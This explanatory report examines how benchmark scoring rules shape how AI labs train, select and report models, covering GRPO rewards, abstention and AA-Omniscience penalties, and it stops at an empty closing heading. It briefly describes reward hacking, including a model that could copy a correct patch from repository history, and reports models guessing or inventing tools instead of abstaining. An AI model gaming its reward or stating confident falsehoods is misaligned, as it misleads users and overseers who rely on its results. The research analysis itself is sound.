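# How leaderboard scoring rules shape the way AI labs train, choose and report their models

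## How a benchmark score reaches a training decision

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their results on one or more benchmarks. Every benchmark has a scoring rule that turns a model's outputs into a number. On SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks drawn from real software repositories, a model earns credit for a code change only if the changed program passes tests the model could not see. On Text Arena's coding section, once known as WebDev Arena, users request a website, compare the versions built by two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from paired contests, turns those votes into a score.

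AI labs publish benchmark scores when they release a model. They also use the scores, or the graders that produce them, during development, so a scoring rule can affect how the model behaves.

Development begins with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Post-training, which usually has several stages, then teaches the model to answer, reason and act as its developer wants. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, its internal numerical settings, to make high-reward attempts more likely. When a program or an answer key decides the reward, this is usually called RL with verifiable rewards. Labs save versions of the model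 along the way, called checkpoints, and test them. NVIDIA's technical report on an open model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), gives scores of 34.5, 44.5, 50.8 and 54.0 for four successive checkpoints on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

A benchmark question and an RL training task are built in much the same way. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research institute Epoch AI. They describe a training task as a prompt plus a grader, set in an "environment", the software in which the model acts. Labs can use the same environment for RL, for benchmarking or for generating worked examples. An employee of one supplier estimated that demand for RL use was 10 to 20 times demand for benchmarking.

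### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

Many labs now run RL with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. According to *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a GRPO variant, DeepSeek introduced the method in DeepSeekMath and later applied it at larger scale in DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek still used GRPO for the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers, and the grader gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. Each answer then receives an "advantage", which in its simplest form is its own reward minus the group's average:

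A_i = r_i − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. NVIDIA sampled 16 answers per prompt for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Suppose 4 of the 16 pass, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average score is 0.25, and subtracting it from each answer's score gives passing answers an advantage of 0.75 and failing answers an advantage of −0.25.

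The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. With a pass rate of p, a passing answer then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is about 1.7 when 4 of 16 answers pass and about 3.9 when only 1 of 16 does. The non-profit lab Ai2 dropped the division when it trained the models in *Olmo 3* (2025), arguing that dividing gives too much weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model.

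If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Ai2 discards such groups, and several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as depending entirely on an answer's value relative to the other answers to the same prompt. The grader alone sets that value, so training treats a careful answer and a careless one alike if they earn the same reward, and favours the careless one if it earns more.

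Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A benchmark score measures ability, and labs can make it a target in several ways. In RL, this failure is called reward hacking, which the US standards agency NIST describes as models converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward.

### Four routes from score to model

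The most direct route is to use a benchmark's grader, or a copy of it, as the training reward. For the software-engineering part of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training, NVIDIA had a model work through a code repository over many turns, ran hidden tests on the resulting patch and used the pass-or-fail result as the reward in GRPO. SWE-bench scores patches in essentially the same way. NVIDIA also had to stop the model from finding the correct patch in the repository's history, because copying it would have earned the same reward as solving the problem. It deleted every later version of the code from the training environment and blocked the commands that could have fetched those versions over the network.

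In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) describe training a model with judge prompts from their own company's benchmarks. The company, Surge AI, sells training tasks and also builds benchmarks. To train the model on reading charts, they had a language model judge each answer with the exact prompt that Surge's Chartography benchmark uses. For questions about documents, they used the judge prompt from another Surge benchmark, GDP.pdf. Ai2's rewards for Olmo 3 follow benchmarks less closely but use the same kinds of grader: a program that compares mathematical answers with a key, test cases for code, functions that check whether a response obeys stated constraints (some of them taken from the benchmark IFEval), and a language-model judge for chat.

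A reward of this sort can affect the released model indirectly. NVIDIA and DeepSeek each trained more than ten specialist "teachers" and then had a single student model learn from them, a step called distillation. NVIDIA's software-engineering teacher, trained on hidden tests, scored 72.5 on SWE-bench Verified. The student scored 65.8 before distillation and 71.7 after.

Developers also use scores to choose among the many datasets, methods and settings they test. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that scores in effect guide even the choice of architecture. Ai2 has documented this selection process in unusual detail. It tested candidate data mixes for the middle phase of Olmo 3's training in five rounds, and the average benchmark score rose from 49.7 in the first round to 53.1 in the fifth. For supervised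 fine-tuning, it trained at several learning rates and used its evaluation suite to pick the best candidates. It then tried informal "vibe-test" questions on those candidates, and merged two checkpoints to make the final version.

A filter involves no reward but still pushes a model towards whatever the benchmark suite measures. In one of Ai2's experiments, a mix heavy in web text and question answering scored within a point of the final mix on all three measures of knowledge and question answering. But it scored only 27.5 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mix, and 11.9 in code, compared with 31.2. If Ai2's suite had left out mathematics and code, the lab would have had almost no reason to prefer the mix it chose.

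When a lab picks the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score, it selects partly for luck. When Ai2 ran the same models repeatedly on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the scores varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If a lab chose the best of ten equally good checkpoints on GPQA alone, and the noise were normally distributed, the winner's score would overstate its ability by about 2.3 points on average. Averaging across many benchmarks removes much of this error. Labs can also avoid this bias in the scores they report by selecting on one set of tasks and reporting on another. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on training agents for command-line work, chose the checkpoint with the highest success rate on separate validation tasks and reserved Terminal-Bench for reporting.

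A lab can also build or buy training tasks that resemble a benchmark. NVIDIA trained one of Nemotron 3 Ultra's teacher models for "the types of tasks measured by the GDPval benchmark", which consists of professional assignments such as preparing a spreadsheet or a report. NVIDIA chose training tasks from the data company AfterQuery because, like GDPval's, they involve reading source files, doing several steps of analysis, and producing a finished product for a judge. The student model's GDPval score rose from 28.9 before distillation to 46.7 after it. For web search, NVIDIA worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer, and recorded example solutions in the same software, or harness, that it uses for the search benchmark BrowseComp.

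The trade in such material is sizeable. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. They also mention that the company Prime Intellect offers bounties for environments, including some that reproduce prominent benchmarks.

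Buying tasks that resemble a benchmark's is different from training on its test questions. Mehta and Chen removed every coding task whose repository appears in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro or a third benchmark, DeepSWE, along with charts and documents that matched those in the two Surge benchmarks. Ai2 also searched its data for overlaps, and found complete test or validation sets inside existing public datasets. This filtering removes the benchmark's questions but leaves its task format and grader, so models still train under its scoring rule.

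Labs also choose which results to publish and how to measure them. For Olmo 3's post-training results, Ai2 added harder benchmarks and dropped ones it considered noisy or saturated (models already score too near the top for the test to separate them). It also held every model to the same limit of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of text. Ai2 noted that some competitors would probably score better with a higher limit, such as K2 V2, whose developers use 128,000. A common limit simplifies comparison, and Ai2 disclosed it, so the choice isn't improper, but it can lower a competitor's rank without any change in either model. The next lab has to beat the published results, so reporting choices can also affect training.

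### Training signal, selection and product decision

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, separates three levels at which incentives act on a model. The first is the training-time gradient, which a benchmark affects when its questions are used as RL data. Ravikumar's example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which only a matching number earns a reward. The second is evaluation-time selection, in which benchmark results determine which finished models are judged best. The third is the deployment-time product decision, where the real consequences of a mistake matter, for instance in medicine or law. On this account, changing a benchmark's scoring rule affects selection, but it affects the gradient only if the benchmark is also used as training data, and it does not affect the product decision.

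The distinction helps show how far a reform could reach, but the documented cases don't fit it neatly. Ravikumar places selection at the ranking of releases, whereas Ai2 selected on scores throughout development, long before it had a release to rank. NVIDIA's GDPval teacher fits poorly for a different reason. Its training tasks imitate the benchmark but don't come from it, so a new scoring rule for GDPval would change the training signal only if someone rewrote the tasks to match.

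### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that a scoring rule changed a model, or a lab's conduct, comes in four grades, one of which is a lab's own statement. We know from NVIDIA's sentence about GDPval what that teacher was for, but not how many points the effort added. Labs also decide what to disclose. The detailed recipes above come from developers of open models, while the market that Barber and Denain describe remains largely undisclosed.

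A grader shared by training and the benchmark is a different kind of evidence, because it doesn't require guessing the developer's motive. If the same tests, answer key or judge prompt determines both the reward and the score, then training pushed the model towards that scoring rule. This doesn't show how far the model moved.

To measure the effect of their RL training, Mehta and Chen compared NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super with and without it, using the same tasks, software and settings. On GDP.pdf, whose judge prompt was used to compute the reward, the share of attempts that met every criterion rose from 10.4% to 24.2%. Some gains were narrow. The model trained on charts gained 11.2 points on Chartography with the code and cropping tools used in training, but only 0.2 points without them. The model trained on software tasks gained 5.2 points on SWE-bench Pro V2 and nothing measurable on SWE-bench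 Verified. So the training worked, at least on tests similar to it in form and conditions. The experiment doesn't show how much the borrowed judge prompt contributed, because Mehta and Chen ran no version with the same documents and a different prompt. Surge also has a commercial interest in the result.

The weakest grade of evidence is a before-and-after comparison, in which a benchmark becomes prominent and the next model does better on it. A lab usually changes the data, the method and often the test settings between two versions, so one cannot tell from the order of events which change mattered. The student's 17.8-point rise on GDPval, for example, came after a brief round of imitation on the teachers' own kind of data, followed by distillation from a set of teachers. NVIDIA can attribute 11.4 of those points to the imitation round only because it also ran the distillation without it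 and got 35.3. An outsider with only the two headline scores could not have separated the effects of the two steps.

A higher benchmark score also doesn't show that anyone trained for the benchmark. Mehta and Chen trained one version of their model solely on questions about PDF documents, and it gained 8.0 points on AutomationBench, a test of office work done through software interfaces. Someone who saw only the scores might reasonably have concluded that Surge had trained for AutomationBench.

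## Right-or-wrong scoring and the incentive to guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" score the same. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues argue that this rule helps explain why language models still hallucinate, that is, confidently state plausible falsehoods. Three of the four authors are current or former OpenAI employees.

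They don't blame scoring for the errors in the first place. Those begin in pretraining, and would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. They then test the classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. If err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_c is the classifier's error rate, then

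err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is also small, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A classifier that has never seen a person's birthday cannot pick out the true date, so err_c is high and the model's error rate must be high too. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because those appear many times in the data.

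Post-training could prevent much hallucination by teaching the model to abstain when it doesn't know, and several techniques do reduce it. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because these techniques tend to lower the scores labs use to judge their models.

### When a guess pays

If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, right-or-wrong scoring gives an answer p points on average and an abstention 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which abstaining is never the best response, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer. At least one of the finitely many possible responses is correct, so at least one must have some chance of being correct, and giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining.

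Guessing can raise a model's expected score even when the chance of being right is small. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. The expected gain is much larger on multiple-choice tests. Ravikumar points out that a blind guess on MMLU, which has four options per question, is worth a quarter of a point on average. A model with a search engine still benefits from guessing whenever the search fails to settle the question.

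Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, while a right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. Answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, so it beats abstaining only if

p > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.6 points on average with a penalty of 1 and 0.2 with a penalty of 3. With a penalty of 9, it scores −1 on average, so the model should not answer.

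A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 0 for an error and partial credit t = L/(1 + L) for abstaining, where L is the penalty for an error under negative marking. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts these scores into the negative-marking scores, so both schemes rank models identically.

Examiners have long known that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* article, list exams that penalise wrong answers or once did, including India's engineering and medical entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. No formula supplies the right value of L, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up capacity limit for a lift could do a great deal.

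### Two models rescored

OpenAI's post compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Anyone can rescore these results by subtracting L points for each error:

| Penalty per error (L) | GPT-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
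|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | −212 | −651 |

The order flips where 24 − 75L equals 22 − 26L, which is at a penalty L of about 0.04. (The published percentages are rounded, so the crossing point lies between 0.02 and 0.06.) A user would prefer o4-mini only if they thought a wrong answer was less than about one twenty-fifth as bad as a right answer is good. Per 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than its successor and got 2 more right and 49 more wrong.

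When L is 1 or more, both scores are negative, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat both with a score of 0. A penalised score is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows.

Kalai and colleagues ran a test that helps show whether o4-mini's small lead in accuracy comes from knowledge or from its readiness to guess. They gave the SimpleQA questions to o4-mini and to a model they call GPT-5-mini, first in the usual form and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit. In the usual form, o4-mini led 20.6% to 16.0%. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini led 21.8% to 20.2%, because its abstentions fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5%.

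In the same figures, GPT-5-mini's correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its errors by 55.9 when it stopped abstaining. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly been abstaining when it should.

### How common the rule is

To find out how far leading benchmarks reward guessing, Kalai and colleagues examined the ten benchmarks used by four leaderboards in mid-2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on their own. Nine of the ten benchmarks, including GPQA, IFEval and two sets of mathematics problems, mark answers simply right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

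The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, guessing may earn a higher score than admitting ignorance. Under the grading instructions, a fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations, gets a 5 or 6, while one that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets a 3 or 4. An "I don't know" could easily fall into the lower band.

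Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues don't regard this as a substitute for a penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered every question incorrectly, with 0% confidence each time, would have a calibration error of zero, the best possible score.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and three of them appear on both curated leaderboards. The survey covers how the benchmarks award points, not how much weight labs give them. Kalai and colleagues do note that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on several of the ten or similar benchmarks, and that OpenAI has published results on several too. Some benchmarks outside the ten are also exceptions. HELM's much larger collection includes a test of social bias in which the correct answer is often that nobody can tell, and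 AA-Omniscience, a newer leaderboard for factual knowledge, deducts points for wrong answers.

### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to penalize wrong answers, because a lab can ignore separate hallucination tests if its headline scores depend on accuracy. They also want each question to state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. A question might say that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. A model can then guess freely on one test and abstain more on another, so no single penalty has to suit every use.

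They took a simple method for reducing hallucinations and asked whether each kind of scoring would encourage a lab to adopt it. In this method, a model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

They tried this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using default settings. The table shows each model's average score without and with the check.

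| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

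The check lowered every model's score in the first column, which is the usual way of reporting SimpleQA. But it also cut the error rate from about 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. These rates come from subtracting the second column from the first, because the score at L = 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A lab that looked only at accuracy would have seen a loss of 13 points for Grok 4 and 7 for GPT-5, and might well have dropped the idea.

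With the rule stated, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage a lab to adopt the method. The results support this, with two qualifications. First, the check also helped every model at L = 1 when the question didn't mention the penalty, so a leaderboard could create much of the incentive by deducting points without telling the model. Second, abstaining would be pointless at L = 0 with the rule stated, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead. The small gains there come from having a second answer to choose from, not from reduced guessing.

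Stating the rule affected the models even without the consistency check. When Grok 4 was told that errors carried a penalty of 1, its score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as it rose with the check alone. Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the clearest tendency to abstain less when errors carried no penalty. When told there was none, it gained 9 points of accuracy, and its deficit against GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4. Most of its deficit on the ordinary test therefore came from its greater caution.

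Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics have a weakness, because people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model might learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess confidently when none is stated.

### The same rule as a training reward

The experiment shows which methods a lab would find attractive under a given scoring rule, but it didn't change any model's weights. A right-or-wrong rule can also change a model directly when a lab uses it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

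The effect is easy to calculate for GRPO, the method that compares a group of answers to the same prompt. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage (its reward minus the group's average) can never be positive. Suppose a model tries a question 16 times, abstains in 8 attempts and guesses in the other 8, and one guess is right. The average reward is 0.0625, so the correct guess has an advantage of 0.9375 and each of the other 15 attempts has −0.0625. The advantages add up to +0.5 for the guesses and −0.5 for the abstentions. Training will therefore tend to make the model guess more, even though seven of its eight guesses were wrong.

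A right-or-wrong reward can't directly teach a model to answer questions that have no answer, because every attempt scores zero. Any habit of answering them has to carry over from questions where guessing sometimes worked.

There is evidence that it does carry over. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and others leave out necessary information. One, for example, asks for a dog's dose of medicine without giving the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, they took problems from existing benchmarks and deleted everything before the final question. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, by saying it doesn't know, asking for details or pointing out what is missing. A language model judges whether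 each response abstains, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, and often invented information that was missing from the question. Letting one of them, s1.1, think longer made it more accurate on solvable problems but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse.

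That 24% is the most quoted result, but it rests on two pairs of models and doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because both reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions, not through RL of their own. Tülu 3, an open model family, allows a more direct comparison because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and during the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers. It then fell in the final stage, RL with verifiable rewards on mathematics and instruction-following. The larger, 70-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern.

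Even here, the reward may not be the only cause. Tülu's abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any right-or-wrong reward was applied. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. The same could be true of the RL stage. If every problem in the training set has an answer, a model may learn to treat all problems as answerable, whatever the scoring rule.

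In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) looked for the same habit in how models use software tools. They wrote requests that a model could fulfil only with one particular tool, then withheld that tool or supplied an irrelevant one. The correct response was to state that the right tool wasn't available. They counted how often a model instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

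In one experiment, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of math problems that involve no tools. As the model became more accurate at math, it also invented or misused tools more often in both versions of the test. In Ravikumar's view, the training taught the model a general policy of always producing an answer, which it then applied to requests it should have declined.

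Another experiment by Yin and colleagues casts doubt on that reading, or at least on whether the reward is a sufficient explanation. They trained two versions of the same model on tool-use tasks with identical data and rewards, but one had to write out its reasoning before acting and the other acted at once. Before training, the model hallucinated on 34.8% of the requests that came with no tool. After training, the rate rose to 41.4% for the version that acted at once and 90.2% for the one that reasoned first. Switching on Qwen3-8B's built-in thinking mode, which involves no training, also raised misuse from 36.2% to 56.8% in the test with an irrelevant tool.

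Yin and colleagues conclude that the effect has more to do with reasoning than with RL in general. But the version that reasoned first also learned its task much better, raising its score from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other reached 0.28. More thorough learning from the same reward might account for part of the gap. The experiment cannot show the effect of giving no credit for abstaining, because both versions used the same reward. Isolating that effect takes two training runs that differ only in the reward for abstaining, and researchers have since tried three-way rewards that score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

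*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again found that reasoning models are worse at abstaining than their instruction-tuned counterparts, and attributed the gap to reasoning fine-tuning. The models also wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. The weakness therefore extends beyond the 2024 and early 2025 models in AbstentionBench, but this comparison, too, doesn't separate the effect of the scoring rule from the rest of reasoning training.

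### Other reasons why models guess

Human raters, rather than benchmarks, could be the reason models guess confidently. Post-training often uses people's preferences between answers, and if people prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, a model will learn to sound confident however benchmarks are scored. Tülu 3 is weak evidence against this, since its abstention mostly improved during preference training and fell only in the later stage that used verifiable rewards. Kalai and colleagues' preprint also cites work in which training on preferences reduced some kinds of hallucination, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But results from one model family don't show what raters reward in general, and raters who can't check a fact may still favour the more confident answer.

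Models may also guess because they overestimate their chance of being right, rather than because the scoring rewards guessing. The open-rubric experiment provides good evidence of such overconfidence. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check. They were told the penalties and could have scored zero by always abstaining, but they answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong. Changing the scoring rule would expose this problem but wouldn't by itself improve the models' judgement.

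Still, models often show signs of uncertainty and answer anyway. The consistency check works only because a model's two answers tend to disagree when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed doubts in their chains of thought and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the latter. Training that never rewarded models for acting on their doubts would be expected to produce this failure. Such training could also cause overconfidence, because a right-or-wrong reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a known fact and gives the model no incentive to learn the difference. These explanations are therefore more compatible with the scoring-rule explanation than they first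 appear.

There is much less evidence that leaderboards shape labs' decisions. Kalai and colleagues prove what a test-taker should do to maximise its score, but they don't measure how often labs have preferred a model that guesses to one that abstains. OpenAI goes a little further in its post, describing accuracy scoreboards as "motivating developers to build models that guess rather than hold back". As a leading lab, OpenAI is well placed to know this, but it is writing about developers in general and identifies no release or experiment in which this motive decided the outcome.

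Some releases suggest that the pressure to guess has limits. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and it made about a third as many errors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which abstained on roughly a third of SimpleQA questions and was less accurate as a result. Ravikumar, who shares Kalai and colleagues' view of benchmarks, acknowledges that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed models. Labs may care little about a couple of points on SimpleQA, and might have chosen differently if they had lost as much on SWE-bench. Testing this would require a lab's records of the candidate models it rejected, with their accuracy and error rates.

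## Leaderboards that charge for wrong answers

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers. In January 2026 it added the results to its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. This allows a rough before-and-after test of whether labs respond to the scoring rules of prominent leaderboards. If they do, models released afterwards should guess less and abstain more.

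Artificial Analysis hoped for this effect. Its launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives models "(and the labs training them)" a reason to attempt every question. The company also released 600 of the questions to help labs build more reliable models.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, ranging from law and health to software engineering. A software agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. One question in the test asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model being tested has no search tool. It is told to admit when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer, but it isn't told how many points it loses for an error.

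A second language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct answer earns 1 point, an incorrect one loses 1, and the other two grades score 0. The net score is the average multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. Answering a question scores the same on average as not attempting it when the chance of being right is 50%.

Artificial Analysis also reports accuracy and a hallucination rate:

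hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although it was less accurate (36%) than Grok 4 and GPT-5 (both 39%). Its hallucination rate was 48%, compared with 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5.

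### What the Intelligence Index rewards

The Intelligence Index counts accuracy and non-hallucination (1 minus the hallucination rate) as separate components instead of using the net score. In v4.0 (January 2026), each made up 6.25% of the index. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy twice the weight of non-hallucination in v4.1, at 8% and 4%. The version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 10% and 5% for v4.2 in September and the same weights for v5.0 in October.

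The penalty for a wrong answer can be calculated from these weights. If M is the share of questions that a model doesn't answer correctly and h is its hallucination rate, the benchmark contributes 10(1 − M) + 5(1 − h) points to the v5.0 index, out of a possible 15.

Now suppose the model attempts a small extra share x of the questions, on which it would otherwise have abstained. Each outcome has a different effect:

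- If the answers are right, accuracy rises by x. But M shrinks, so the model's existing errors make up a larger part of it, and h rises by about hx/M.
- If they are wrong, accuracy stays the same and h rises by x/M.

With a probability p of being right, the attempt raises the index on average only if

p(10 − 5h/M) > (1 − p) × 5/M

which simplifies to

p > 1/(2M + 1 − h)

With the equal weights of v4.0, the same steps give p > 1/(M + 1 − h).

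If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 25 wrongly and abstains on 25, M and h are both 0.5. Under v5.0, answering one more question correctly raises the index by about 0.05 points and answering one more wrongly lowers it by 0.1, so the model should answer only if it is at least 67% sure. Under v4.0 the threshold was 100%, so even an answer the model was certain of would not raise the index. If the index counted only accuracy, the threshold would be zero.

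The threshold can even exceed 100%, which happens when h is greater than M under v4.0, or greater than 2M under v5.0. A model then scores higher by withholding an answer that is certain to be right, because the higher hallucination rate would lower its score by more than the higher accuracy would raise it. The hallucination rate rises because its denominator shrinks as the model gets more questions right. The net score doesn't have this flaw, since a right answer always adds a point.

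### Models that guessed less

Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out within days of the benchmark, so the benchmark can't have influenced its training. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model took first place with a net score of 13 but had a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines this rate as incorrect answers divided by all answers. That cannot be right, because the same article gives the model's accuracy as 54%. The model was wrong on about 40% of all questions. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*.

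The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate of only 50%. On the March 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, its net score was 33, compared with 16 for Gemini 3 Pro. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 55.3% compared with 55.9%, so the higher score came from giving fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers, which is accuracy minus net score, fell from about 40% of all questions to 22%.

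At v4.0 weights, that change added about 2.5 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's Intelligence Index score. If the same 12.5% of the index had depended on accuracy alone, the model's score would have fallen by just under 0.1 points.

Google's hallucination rates then fell much further. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon also has the highest net score, 54. That score and its hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and fewer than 5% wrongly.

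xAI's Grok models followed a similar path. Grok 4 had a rate of 64% in November 2025. By April 2026, Grok 4.20 was at 22% and a revised version at 17%, then the lowest on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. But the revised version probably also answered fewer questions correctly. It wasn't among the top three on net score, where third place went to a score of 20, so its accuracy cannot have been above about 32%. Grok 4's was 41% in March. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up wrong answers while keeping its right ones, and the Grok figures don't establish that xAI managed the same.

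### Models that did not

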